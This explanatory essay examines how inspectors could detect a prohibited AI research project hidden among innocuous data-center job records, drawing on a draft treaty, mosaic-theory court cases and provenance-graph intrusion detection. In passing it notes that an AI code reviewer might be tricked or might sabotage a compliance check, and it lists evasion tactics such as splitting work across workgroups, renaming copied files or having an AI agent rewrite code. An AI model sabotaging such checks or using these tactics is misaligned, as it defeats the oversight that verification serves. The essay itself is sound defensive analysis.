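# Inferring a prohibited AI project from many innocuous job records

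## What the logs record and what the agreement forbids

Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would forbid some kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) research, much as states already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. Inspectors could check compliance partly by examining the logs of data centers, the buildings that house the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Each log entry, called a job record, describes one unit of computing work, such as a training run, a data-processing task, or a session in which an AI agent writes and runs code on its own.

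A research project can break the agreement even if every job in it is permitted. A team might filter a collection of text, train a small model on it and then score the model, and many teams with permitted aims run the same kinds of jobs every week. The inspector, the person or body that checks the logs for compliance, therefore has to infer the forbidden research, called the restricted project, from jobs that look innocent individually. Intelligence agencies call this mosaic reasoning. The operator, the organisation whose data center produced the logs, may be hiding the project, or one of its own teams may be hiding it from the operator too.

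### Why restrict research and not only chips

Chips are the obvious thing to control because they are expensive, few companies make them, and a large data center is hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a draft treaty built around them. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely. The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run performs. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Runs below 10^22 would need neither approval nor monitoring.

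Such a cap weakens over time, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what takes about 240 times as much computing today. The second half of the draft therefore restricts research on improvements to training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the computing it needs, methods for training across scattered sites that would let developers escape monitoring, and better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, stays legal.

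The agreement's terms "significantly" and "dramatically" describe what a piece of research would achieve if it worked, which logs do not record. The agreement also addresses one way of hiding a project by splitting it up, in which a company in one country employs someone in a second who operates chips in a third. It bans assisting, funding or hosting prohibited research as well as doing it, so that each state is responsible for its own piece. A project can also be split into hundreds of ordinary jobs inside one data center. The ban helps little there, because the inspector still has to notice that the jobs belong together.

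The draft divides restricted research into a controlled part, which states would monitor, and a prohibited part. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up by the draft's lead author, uses "restricted research" for the prohibited part only and takes no position on where its boundary should be. Here, "restricted project" likewise means a body of AI research that the agreement forbids, whatever its individual jobs look like.

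None of this is law, and the draft acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. In late November they reached an understanding that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how that would work. Neither development restricts research, since the first is only a dialogue and the second concerns weapons.

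### Where an inspector would get records

*Article IX* of the draft treaty, which covers checking the research ban, relies mostly on people. Each state would set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalises violations and gives anyone who stumbles on a forbidden result a secure place to report it. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work, and station auditors inside high-risk organisations, including those whose projects are "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". Computing logs come under the draft's article on chips, which has operators declare what their chips are doing and inspectors rerun some of the declared work to check the declarations. That article is mainly meant to catch oversized training runs, and using its records to find forbidden research is a secondary and more difficult task.

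Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms that could help verify a research ban, and the most important division is between those aimed at covert projects and those aimed at declared organisations. A covert project might run in a secret data center, which Scher considers the most difficult challenge. Scher puts most weight on whistleblowers and intelligence work for finding such a project, since log analysis is no use against a data center that nobody knows about. Declared organisations are companies and laboratories whose skills and equipment make violations relatively likely, and which would have to accept monitoring. Inspectors can ask for their logs, so the realistic target for log analysis is a forbidden project hidden within a declared organisation's permitted work. Covert projects may also leave traces in these logs, because a group with a small secret cluster has good reason to use a large monitored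 one to test its ideas at scale.

Four of the mechanisms would supply most of the records. The simplest is recordkeeping, in which the organisation keeps meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs, and gives inspectors a selection on request. Scher thinks organisations would accept this more readily than resident auditors, but that it would provide weaker evidence. AI-assisted code review goes further by having an AI system read all the code, experiment logs and research documents. The system passes on only what bears on compliance, which protects trade secrets. Inspectors would need assurance that the review happens every time it should, that nobody can trick the reviewing system, and that the system is not sabotaging the check.

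Monitoring of inference content applies automatic classifiers to users' requests to AI models and the models' outputs. Inference means running a finished model, as opposed to training one. This monitoring matters more as AI systems take over research work, because a growing share of any project then consists of models working through ideas and writing code. But users can disguise their requests, and the classifiers cover only the chips on which they are installed. The last of the four, broad chip-use monitoring, uses outward signs such as power draw, memory traffic and the user's organisation. It might distinguish training from inference, but Scher warns that most realistic definitions of forbidden research would be harder to enforce from these signals.

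Much of the technical literature on verification is about whether records of computing work are accurate and complete. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how states could confirm that declared work ran as claimed and that the use of every known data center is accounted for. They consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months, and they say that many of the tools have yet to be built or stress-tested. Even if all of the tools worked, an inspector would have an accurate list of jobs without knowing what the jobs were for.

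### Why a single job gives so little away

Inspectors cannot ignore small jobs, because some important AI research needs little computing. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and estimated from the original papers how much computing each one's experiments took. About half could have been developed on a single server with eight H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight chips of an older generation.

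Scher relies on this estimate and converts it to total work, about 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much in a day and a half at full speed, and in practice perhaps within a week. The total is a tenth of the threshold at which the draft treaty would begin to require approval. It covers all the experiments in a paper, so the individual jobs were smaller still.

Barnett's estimate has limits. It counts only published experiments, which leaves out failures and the work of companies that publish little, and it covers only innovations in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text. The hardware behind a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year, and on that trend the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028, though Barnett notes that researchers living under a cap would learn to use less hardware. Scher adds that many ideas that work in small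 experiments fail in large ones, so a project that needs reliable results will eventually have to run jobs big enough to notice. Barnett and Scher are colleagues and co-authors of the draft treaty, so their arguments are not independent. The estimate does support the modest claim that many real steps in AI research fit inside jobs that would not attract attention.

Data centers are full of such jobs, and an inspector would see a stream of small training runs and evaluations in ordinary model development. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two of Meta's research clusters, which ran 4 million jobs in 11 months, or around 11,600 a day between them. Most were small, and less than 1% used 4,000 chips or more. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s during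 a period when one project had it to itself for further training, fine-tuning and evaluation of a language model. Most jobs were small, but a few large ones used most of the chip time. Later, the balance of chip time shifted towards middle-sized jobs as the team moved from big training runs to repeated refinement.

### What a record holds and what a signature proves

A job record can contain few details or many. The program that assigns chips to users can record who submitted the job, which team's allocation it used, when it started, how many chips it held and whether it finished. Sensors can add the power it drew. If the agreement requires it, the record can also identify the version of the code and the data the job read. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a worked example of a log entry for an AI agent that sends an email. The entry holds an identifier that links it to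 entries in other logs, the agent's name and version, the person it acted for, the tool it used, the details it passed to that tool, the permission it relied on and the time. The same fields would serve an inspector of AI research if the agent had started a training run instead.

Operators can sign these entries digitally. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the entry since the operator signed it. Operators can also chain the entries, so that each contains a fingerprint of the one before. A chain exposes later edits, provided somebody outside the organisation holds a copy of an earlier fingerprint to compare against.

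Neither device can reveal a job that was never logged. Zhao reports an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the record that an agent's own software kept. The chain over that record caught none of them, while a log kept outside the software caught all 28. Checking whether a log is complete requires a second record from a separate source, such as the network equipment or the power meter.

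Purpose is even harder to establish from logs. In Zhao's example, the log shows that a confirmation came from a particular user's account, but no record can show what that person understood or intended. Zhao also proves that if two histories would leave exactly the same records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, no reliable rule that reads only those records can settle the claim. A restricted project whose log matched an innocent team's log in every detail would therefore be undetectable from the log.

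Real projects seldom match so perfectly. A team with a forbidden aim may run its jobs in a different order, or reuse its outputs in ways that are less common among permitted teams. These differences don't prove on their own that a project is forbidden, but they change the probability that it is.

### A running example and four measures

In this invented example, which uses round numbers, a data center logs 1,000,000 jobs in one month. That is about three times the combined monthly traffic of Meta's two clusters, a plausible load for a large site where both people and AI agents start jobs. The jobs come from 500 workgroups, which each run 2,000. A workgroup is a team whose jobs the operator logs under one heading. One workgroup may be hiding a restricted project of 400 jobs, which aims to develop a training method that would dramatically reduce the computing needed for a general-purpose model.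 Those 400 jobs are a fifth of the workgroup's activity and 0.04% of the log, so an inspector who read only a random sample of records would see few of them. The project's jobs are of five kinds, all common in permitted work.

| Kind of job | Ordinary permitted use | Use in the restricted project |
|---|---|---|
| Small training run | Adapting a model to a company's documents | Comparing the new method with the old one |
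| Data filtering | Removing duplicates and spam | Choosing text that suits the new method |
| Synthetic text (text written by an AI model) | Practice examples for a customer-service model | Extra training material for the new method |
| Evaluation | Checking quality before a release | Measuring how much the new method gains |
| Code tuning | Making an existing service cheaper to run | Making the new method fast enough to scale up |

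Suppose the inspector runs a test on a workgroup's records that either raises a flag or doesn't. A flag means that the records need a closer look. It falls well short of a finding, which is the formal conclusion that somebody broke the agreement. Four quantities determine how useful a flag is.

The base rate is the share of examined workgroups that run a restricted project. If one of the 500 does, the base rate is 0.2%. The detection rate is the share of restricted projects that the test flags, so a test that flags 8 out of 10 has a detection rate of 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent workgroups that the test flags. At 1%, it would flag about five of the 499 innocent workgroups in the example. This rate can also be given per record, and since each workgroup here has 2,000 records, it is important to know whether a figure is per workgroup or per record.

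The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is if there is a restricted project than if there is none. If 30% of workgroups with a restricted project would tune training code and generate synthetic text in the same week, and 10% of innocent workgroups would too, that pattern has a likelihood ratio of 3. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the probability of a restricted project unchanged, and evidence with a ratio below 1 lowers it. A flag's likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 80 for the test above.

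Some of these quantities are harder to estimate than others. An inspector could estimate the false-positive rate by running the test on teams whose work is already well understood. Estimating the detection rate requires restricted projects to test on, and there are none while no agreement is in force. Researchers would have to stage them, and the estimate would be accurate only if real violators behaved like the staged ones. Likelihood ratios have the same problem, because one of the two probabilities in each ratio describes how violating teams behave. The base rate of one in 500 is an assumption.

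## Mosaic reasoning in intelligence work and in court

Intelligence analysts assume that facts that are useless individually can be revealing together. For example, someone who knows about a railway timetable, a cancelled holiday and an order for winter boots may be able to guess where an army is going. American lawyers call this idea the mosaic theory. The US government has used it to keep documents secret, arguing that an enemy might fit them together, and to justify detaining people, arguing that its own analysts have already fitted the pieces together. An inspector who accuses an operator based on many job records is making much the same argument as the government did in the detention cases. The earlier secrecy cases clearly show how the argument can go wrong.

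### Secrecy cases

The Freedom of Information Act lets members of the public request records from federal agencies, subject to nine exemptions. The first covers information that the executive branch has properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. To withhold a document that looks harmless on its own, an agency can use the mosaic theory to argue that an adversary might combine it with other information, and that nobody knows what else the adversary has.

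The main history of this argument is *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* by David Pozen (2005). Pozen found that the law had barely changed for years until agencies began to press the argument more aggressively after the September 11 attacks. The D.C. Circuit (2003), the federal appeals court in Washington, allowed the Justice Department to withhold the names of people it had detained while investigating the attacks. Many of the criminal charges against them had no direct connection to terrorism. The government argued that a full list would help al-Qaida work out how the investigation was going, and the majority deferred to that judgement. Gladys Kessler, the trial judge who had ordered the department to release names, and David Tatel, who dissented on appeal, later wrote two of the main opinions in the detention cases.

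Pozen calls the theory "essentially valid" but objects that agencies apply it by making unfalsifiable claims, which invite abuse. Jaffer (2010) makes a similar complaint in *The Mosaic Theory*. The theory is uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but litigants usually use it to argue for something.

A mosaic argument can make a general claim or a specific one. The general claim is that some combination of documents, including the disputed one, could reveal a secret, which is true of almost any document. The specific claim is that the disputed document, together with others the adversary probably has, would reveal a particular secret. That claim needs evidence about what the other documents are, who holds them and what a reader could conclude from the set. If an agency proves only the general claim, it gives the judge no testable grounds for accepting the specific one.

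Judges have often accepted the mosaic argument anyway. Pozen said in a WNYC Studios radio interview, *Sum of Its Parts*, that challengers had beaten it only once in cases under the act. More generally, Perlin (2020) reports that many commentators suspect courts of rubber-stamping the government's claims under the first exemption, although Congress wanted judges to examine them afresh. A long run of government victories doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, since agencies might have withheld only what was dangerous. But if nobody has to say which pieces fit together, we can't tell from the record of wins and losses whether agencies were careful.

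Intelligence officials reply that the meaning of an item depends on context that outsiders lack. In a 1983 case about a former CIA officer's writing, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the "mosaic-like nature of intelligence gathering" requires a broad view of the information. An agency also cannot explain in open court which pieces fit together without showing adversaries how to combine them. This is a good reason to keep the explanation from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from the judge, who can read classified evidence in private.

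Agencies can also test the theory. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), a case about the FBI's own records on the subject, Judge Williams recounts that the bureau's director, William Webster, published an article in 1982 describing a test called "Operation Mosaic". In a good test, analysts would try to work out the secret from the innocuous documents alone. Their failure would count against withholding the documents. Researchers could similarly test an inspector's method by hiding a staged project in a real log.

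An operator could also use the mosaic theory against the inspector. Job records detailed enough to expose a restricted project may also expose a company's legitimate research plans, even if no single record does. American judges have recognised a similar problem in police surveillance. According to Just Security, a website on national security law, Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported some version of a mosaic approach to privacy, in which the length of the monitoring and the amount of information matter. An operator who objects on these grounds should have to show which records would reveal which secret, as Pozen asks of the government.

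### Ahmed: the tiles and the glue

In the Guantánamo cases the government had to defend its own inference, whereas in secrecy cases it only has to predict what somebody else might infer. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that prisoners at the US naval base in Guantánamo Bay could ask federal judges to review their detention. The judges generally required the government to show that a prisoner was more likely than not to have been part of al-Qaida, the Taliban or an associated force, or to have substantially supported one. Direct evidence was often scarce, so the government asked judges to consider travel routes, lodgings, acquaintances and other prisoners' statements together.

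*Ahmed v. Obama* (2009) concerned Alla Ali Bin Ali Ahmed, who had been held since 2002, when he was a teenager. Pakistani police had arrested him at a guesthouse in Faisalabad, and he said he had gone to Pakistan to study the Koran. The government alleged, among other things, that he had trained and fought in Afghanistan and had travelled with fighters. It relied mainly on accounts from four fellow prisoners, and argued that the evidence formed a mosaic even if no single piece proved much.

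Kessler accepted that intelligence agencies reason this way, but said that their standards cannot govern a court. She wrote that a mosaic is "only as persuasive as the tiles which compose it and the glue" between them. She presumed that the government's documents were genuine records, because the government had kept them in the ordinary course of business, but she refused to presume that their contents were true. Many of them reported second-hand or third-hand remarks, none claimed to be word for word, and there were allegations of torture.

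Many pieces of evidence in the mosaic were unreliable. One witness had only "overheard" conversations about Ahmed and did not say who was talking. Another had been diagnosed with psychosis and said that interrogators had tortured him, and the government produced no evidence to dispute that claim.

The glue was also weak, because the only direct evidence that Ahmed had trained might have been true but about someone else. This part of the case is the closest to a problem an inspector would have with job records. The evidence was a nine-word statement that identified the trainee by a nickname and the number 191, a prisoner number at Bagram, an American prison in Afghanistan. On the second day of the hearing, the government conceded, at least provisionally, that two prisoners at Bagram had been number 191. The other one had admitted to military training. The nickname was so common that a search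 of the government's files would return thousands of hits.

The same problem undermined the corroboration. The government said it could not be a coincidence that several witnesses knew Ahmed by the same nickname. Kessler answered that nobody could tell whether they had all been describing the same man. She took a similar view of the evidence about who ran the guesthouse, finding the connections "too weak and attenuated". She then considered all the evidence together, concluded that it did not make the government's case more likely than not, and granted Ahmed's petition for release.

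### Al-Adahi: adding up weak evidence

Three months later Kessler ordered the release of another prisoner, a Yemeni security guard named Mohammed Al-Adahi. The government appealed, and a unanimous three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit reversed her in *Al-Adahi v. Obama*. Randolph (2010) wrote the panel's scathing opinion.

Al-Adahi admitted most of the facts but denied having been part of al-Qaida. In 2001 he took his sister to Afghanistan to join her husband, a close associate of Osama bin Laden. Bin Laden hosted a celebration of the marriage, sat next to Al-Adahi at the meal, and summoned him to a second meeting a few days later. Al-Adahi then stayed at a guesthouse for al-Qaida recruits and spent seven to ten days at an al-Qaida training camp, which he said had expelled him for smoking. He left Afghanistan on a bus full of wounded fighters.

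Kessler had considered these facts one at a time, finding that the meetings with bin Laden could not prove membership, that the guesthouse was "not in itself sufficient", and that the camp was not sufficient either. According to Randolph, this ignored conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. In an example he borrowed from the mathematician John Allen Paulos, a person picked at random from a phone book probably does not weigh more than 250 pounds, but the chance is much higher if the person is known to be over six feet four. A judge who discards each fact because it proves nothing alone, and then considers the next without it, will never find a circumstantial case convincing.

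The court also faulted Kessler for giving no weight to how much Al-Adahi knew about twelve men who worked for bin Laden, including which one was a trained sniper. Kessler had reasoned that Al-Adahi might have learned this innocently, as some of the men came from his home town. Randolph called this "the fallacy of the possible proof", a phrase from the historian David Hackett Fischer. The judge has to ask how probable an innocent explanation is compared with the government's, not just whether it is possible.

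Randolph is right about both points of logic. Without them, an inspector would have to dismiss every job in a restricted project because some innocent team runs similar jobs. He is less careful with one piece of evidence. Al-Adahi wore a model of Casio watch that the military had linked to al-Qaida, and Kessler had dismissed the watch as evidence because Casio watches were common even in Afghanistan. Randolph replied that the evidence was about a particular man, who had also met bin Laden and attended the camp.

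Suppose members of al-Qaida were twice as likely as other men in Afghanistan to wear the watch, a likelihood ratio of 2. If the other evidence puts the chance that a man is a member at one in a thousand, the watch raises it to about two in a thousand. If the other evidence puts it at one in two, the watch raises it to two in three. So the watch can matter more in Al-Adahi's case than in a stranger's, as Randolph thought, even though the likelihood ratio is the same in both. Kessler's observation that many people wore the watch was relevant to that ratio, but it was a reason to give the watch little weight, and she gave it none.

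Conditional probability also weakens the government's case, which the opinion does not discuss. A man whose sister marries one of bin Laden's associates has a good chance of attending the wedding, meeting the host and hearing about his bodyguards, whether or not he joins al-Qaida. Once the judge knows about the marriage, those facts add less evidence that he joined than they seem to. The marriage does much less to explain the guesthouse and the training camp.

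Those two facts also limit what the case proves about weak evidence. The D.C. Circuit had already suggested in an earlier case that staying at an al-Qaida guesthouse or attending a training camp was "overwhelming" evidence by itself, and Randolph disagreed with Kessler that the camp would have been insufficient alone. Al-Adahi's mosaic included two strong pieces of evidence, and the facts behind them were not in dispute. The decision therefore does not conflict with *Ahmed*, where the evidence was unreliable and some of it may have concerned another man. It also gives an inspector no example of a case built entirely from items as weak as ordinary job records.

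### Latif: how many innocent people take the same road?

*Latif v. Obama* (2011) is a closer comparison, because the judges disagreed about how much weight to give small coincidences. Pakistani forces seized Adnan Latif, a Yemeni, near the Afghan border in late 2001. According to an American interrogation report, he said that a man named Ibrahim recruited him and that the Taliban trained him and put him on the front line. Latif said the report was wrong and that he had travelled to get treatment for an old head injury. A district judge found the report too unreliable and granted his petition. The D.C. Circuit voted two to one to set that decision aside and sent the case back without deciding whether Latif had been a fighter.

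Judge Janice Rogers Brown, writing for the majority, held that courts should presume that officials recorded an interview accurately unless the prisoner showed otherwise. The presumption covers who spoke and what they said, but not whether they were telling the truth. Tatel dissented and would not have applied even this limited presumption to the interview report. He argued that courts presume tax receipts and court records are accurate because the processes that produce them are generally reliable, whereas this report came from a secret wartime process with translators and note-takers of unknown ability.

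Brown also thought the district judge had taken an "unduly atomized" approach by explaining away each coincidence on its own. The names in Latif's innocent story closely matched those in the report. The report named a Taliban commander, Abu Fazl, and Latif remembered an imam called Abdul Fadel. Three fighters in the report had names like those of three teachers he said he had met. Brown asked how likely it was that so many names would match by chance.

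On Tatel's account, the names matched because both versions came from the same interview, not by chance. He compared the interrogation to the children's game of telephone, in which a phrase changes as each player whispers it to the next. If Latif had told the innocent story and the people recording it had garbled parts of it, the names would still match. Since matching names are expected on either account, they are weak evidence for either. The government had better evidence in details that garbling was unlikely to produce, such as the statement that the Taliban had given Latif weapons training. Brown relied on that too, and found it almost inconceivable that a mistake could have created so much incriminating detail.

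The judges also disagreed about Latif's route. Brown pointed out that he had gone from Yemen to Kabul by way of Karachi, Quetta and Kandahar, as many Taliban and al-Qaida recruits had, and that he had left at about the time the Taliban were retreating. Tatel compared this to prosecutors in a drug case saying that the defendant drove north from Miami on Interstate 95, "a known drug route". He argued that this would hardly be worth mentioning, because thousands of people who have nothing to do with drugs drive the same way, whereas driving on a lonely country road would be different. He said the government had to show which kind of road Latif had taken.

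Tatel has the stronger argument. The court's evidence about the route came from interrogations of other prisoners who had taken it. Those interrogations help to show how often recruits used the route, but a likelihood ratio also requires the share of innocent travellers who used it, which can't be estimated from a file of suspected fighters. Brown replied that nothing in the record showed innocent people using the route either. That is a fair point, but it leaves the value of the evidence unknown, and the government had the burden of proof.

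The parties also disputed whether two names belonged to the same man. The government said that the Ibrahim Alawi in Latif's account was really a known al-Qaida recruiter called Ibrahim Ba'alawi. Latif's experts said the names were distinct and both common in Yemen. Latif had described a skinny man with a big beard, aged 30 to 40, with two children, while other prisoners described the recruiter as short, fat, about 27 and the father of one daughter. Brown thought a translator could easily have confused the names, and gave weight to similarities in how the two men operated, including the route along which they sent people.

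Using behaviour to decide whether two names refer to the same man is reasonable, but the route can then be counted twice. It helps to show that Ibrahim was the recruiter, which makes Latif look like a recruit, and it is also used as evidence that Latif travelled like one. Anyone who adds up the evidence has to remember that both points rest on the same fact.

### Police stops and a lower standard

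American police have long been allowed to combine innocent-looking acts, but for a more modest purpose. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective had watched two men repeatedly walk past the same shop window, peer in, and confer on the corner. Looking in a shop window is legal, but the Supreme Court held that the acts together justified stopping the men and, because the detective reasonably feared that they were armed, patting them down for weapons.

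In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), a border patrol agent in Arizona noticed that a minivan's driver slowed down and stared stiffly ahead, that the children in the back had their knees unusually high, and that the van turned off at the last road that would let it avoid a checkpoint. He stopped the van and found marijuana in it. An appeals court considered ten such factors and gave seven no weight, mostly because each had an innocent explanation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this as a "divide-and-conquer" analysis and said an officer may have reasonable suspicion without ruling out innocent conduct.

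The agent's evidence was also better than a list of coincidences. He knew the area, and the van was on an unpaved back road with little ordinary traffic, at an hour when patrols were changing shift. In Tatel's terms, he could explain why this was a country road.

The reasoning in *Arvizu* resembles Randolph's, but a stop is a way of finding out more, and an innocent driver can usually leave after a few minutes. Ahmed had spent seven years in prison when Kessler ruled. Evidence that justifies a stop may be far too weak to justify detention. An inspector's flag is like the stop, and a finding would need a stronger case. *Arvizu* is a good precedent for taking small signs seriously, but it would be a poor one for a finding.

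### What carries over to job records

Job records are easier to authenticate than interrogation reports because operators can sign them and there is no translator to confuse two surnames. Most of the argument about authenticity in the Guantánamo cases would therefore disappear. Accuracy is a separate question, as it was for Kessler. If the scheduling program works properly, the start time it records is likely to be right. But if an employee typed "customer-service evaluation" in another field, Brown's presumption would establish only that the employee typed those words. Tatel's concern about how a document was produced also applies, because the operator's own software may have generated the log.

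Valid signatures on 400 records show that the records are genuine, but not whether the jobs are related. The confusion over prisoner 191 could easily happen in a data center. Two teams might run their jobs through one shared account, so one team's synthetic text and the other's training runs would appear under the same name. An inspector who combined them would have what looked like convincing evidence of a project that nobody was running. A team could also spread a real project over several accounts.

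The distinction between general and specific claims in the secrecy cases also applies here. An inspector could almost certainly find five jobs in the running example's log, one of each kind, that would fit a restricted project if they belonged together. That supports only the general claim that some combination could be incriminating. To make the specific claim, the inspector has to name the jobs, explain what connects them, and give the operator a chance to show that the connection is wrong. In *Ahmed*, the government's concession about the number 191 did more damage than any general argument about mosaics could have.

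Suppose the inspector establishes that one workgroup ran all five kinds of job. Under Randolph's rule, the inspector can't dismiss each kind separately because permitted teams run it too. But by the reasoning in Tatel's interstate example, the inspector must then find out how many permitted teams run all five. If 400 of the 499 innocent workgroups do, the combination is very weak evidence, even if it closely matches what a restricted project would need, but if only two do, it justifies a closer look.

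The double counting in *Latif* is harder to avoid here, because an inspector may have little to link jobs with except their resemblance to a project. If the inspector links a filtering job to a training run because a restricted project would have needed both, the inspector cannot then use the fit between them as evidence of such a project. That would require a separate reason to link the two jobs, such as a record that the training run read the file the filtering job had written.

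## Deciding which jobs belong to one project

An inspector has to decide which jobs belong to a project before asking what the project is for. A restricted project looks like unrelated jobs if the inspector leaves out some of its parts, and an innocent team can look guilty if the inspector includes other people's jobs. Alla Ahmed may have looked guilty in this way because another prisoner shared his number.

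### From a log to a graph

The usual tool is a graph in which each point is a job record. The inspector draws a line between two points when something in the records suggests that the jobs are connected, and notes the reason.

The running example includes five jobs. Job A filters a collection of text and writes the result to a file. Job B generates synthetic text and writes a second file. Job C, a small training run, reads both files and produces a model, which job D evaluates. The inspector can draw three links, with arrows that follow the data from A to C, from B to C, and from C to D. Job E tests faster training code. No other job has read its output, but E and C use the same private code, so the inspector adds a fourth link between them, without an arrow.

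The next step is to look for clusters. The simplest rule puts two jobs in the same cluster if any chain of links connects them, so A and E belong together even though they share nothing directly. With this rule, one false link can merge all of two teams' jobs into one cluster. A more cautious method, community detection, looks for groups of jobs with many links among themselves and few to the rest. Under either method, a cluster is only a candidate project, a set of jobs worth examining together.

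A million jobs form about 500 billion pairs, but a program doesn't need to compare them all. It can list the jobs that used each file, account and code version, and link two jobs only if they appear on the same list.

Some connections between jobs don't appear in the job records. If a researcher reads the score from job D and uses it to decide what to train next, the next training run may share no file with D. If an AI agent both read the score and chose the next run, the log of its session might show the connection.

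### Which links to trust

The strongest link between two jobs is a file that one wrote and the other read, because the second job used the first one's work. Closeness in time is the weakest link. Even strong links can have innocent explanations.

| What two jobs share | What it suggests | How unrelated jobs come to share it |
|---|---|---|
| A file that one wrote and the other read | The second job used the first one's work | A central team prepares data for everybody |
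| Private code or data | The work has a common source | One team copied from another |
| An account | The same person or program started both | Several teams use one account |
| A budget or payment method | The same organisation paid | A department pays for all its teams |
| A starting time | Somebody coordinated them | The site starts many jobs on the hour |

About 23 jobs start every minute in the running example. If the inspector linked all jobs that started within a minute of each other, the average job would have about 46 links, nearly all to jobs in other workgroups, and chains of these links would join most of the log into one cluster. Within a single workgroup, a job starts only about every 22 minutes, so a coincidence there is slightly more informative. Timing is more useful when it repeats. Two accounts that start work within a minute of each other every night for a month probably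 share an owner or an automatic schedule.

Popular files cause a similar problem. Suppose 300 of the 500 workgroups use the same free software library to train models. Linking jobs through that library would merge 600,000 jobs into one cluster, though they share only a standard tool. The same would happen with a public collection of text that many teams use.

The inspector can reduce this problem by giving more weight to rare items. A formula from search engines gives a shared item the weight log₁₀(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of jobs in the log and *n* is the number that used the item. A file that only three of the million jobs used gets a weight of about 5.5, and the library gets about 0.2. The inspector can then ignore links below some cut-off. These weights only help decide which jobs go together. The inspector calculates separately how strongly a cluster points to a restricted project.

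Any cut-off will produce mistakes. An inspector who accepts only passed files will miss job E, and one who accepts shared code might include both E and another team's code tuning. A team can also avoid rare items by using popular data and tools, or disguise a file by copying it under a new name. A digital fingerprint of the contents will expose an exact copy, but not a copy with even one character changed. A sensible inspector would try several cut-offs and distrust any cluster that appears under only one.

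### What intrusion detection has learned

Security researchers have drawn graphs like these for more than twenty years to reconstruct break-ins. A computer's operating system can record each time a program reads a file, starts another program or opens a network connection. Provenance is the history of where something came from, so researchers call a graph of these records a provenance graph.

In 2003 Samuel King and Peter Chen published BackTracker, which starts from a suspicious file or program and traces backwards through everything that could have influenced it. They immediately ran into problems with popular files, such as a list of logged-in users that made every new login appear to depend on all earlier ones. They had BackTracker ignore such files, as well as files that programs had read but nobody had changed during the period.

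Sadegh Milajerdi and colleagues took this further in 2019 with HOLMES, which looks for the typical stages of an attack, such as getting into a machine, exploring the network and sending data out. An administrator may explore the network too, so HOLMES connects the stages only where information could have flowed from one to the next. It also gives less weight to a connection between two events if influence could have passed between them only through several programs with separate origins, because an attacker is less likely to have taken over all of them. Similarly, an inspector could give less weight to a file's connection to a training run if the file reached the run only after several unrelated teams had processed it.

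Kairos, which Zijun Cheng and colleagues published in 2024, doesn't need a description of an attack. It learns a system's normal activity and scores each event by how unusual it is. It then links time periods that share suspicious items, favouring items that are rare in the system's history, and uses community detection to produce a graph small enough for an analyst to read. Orthrus, a 2025 system by Baoxiang Jiang and colleagues, aims to reduce the analyst's work, since many earlier detectors flagged a whole region of the graph and left people to find the few points that mattered.

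Finding a starting point is harder for an inspector of AI research than for an analyst investigating a computer intrusion. Intruders usually do something on a machine that its owner never does, so the analyst can start there. A restricted project can run under valid accounts and use the same tools as everyone else.

AI may also be weakening one of the better links between jobs, which is shared code. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a report by the security company Bitdefender on a hacking group it named SilkParasite. Two of the group's seven remote-access tools had the same overall design, but used different programming languages and communicated in different ways. Bitdefender suspected that somebody had used AI to write both from a single specification, but conceded that the similarity was not conclusive. Uren expects AI to make it much harder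 to work out which hacking activity belongs together. A team with a restricted project could likewise have an AI agent rewrite its code for each workgroup, so that the inspector would find no shared version, although this would not remove the link between a training run and the file it reads.

### Account, team, company or country

The inspector also has to choose a unit, the group whose records are counted together. In the running example, the restricted project's 400 jobs all sit in one workgroup, where they make up a fifth of the activity. If the team spread them evenly over five workgroups, none would stand out, because each would hold only 80 of them, or 4% of its 2,000 jobs, and might run only one of the five kinds.

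Linking individual jobs is a better way to bring the five kinds of job back together than treating the whole data center as one unit, because any large data center runs all five. With these links, the inspector can follow a file from one workgroup to another without assuming that everything the two teams did was part of one project.

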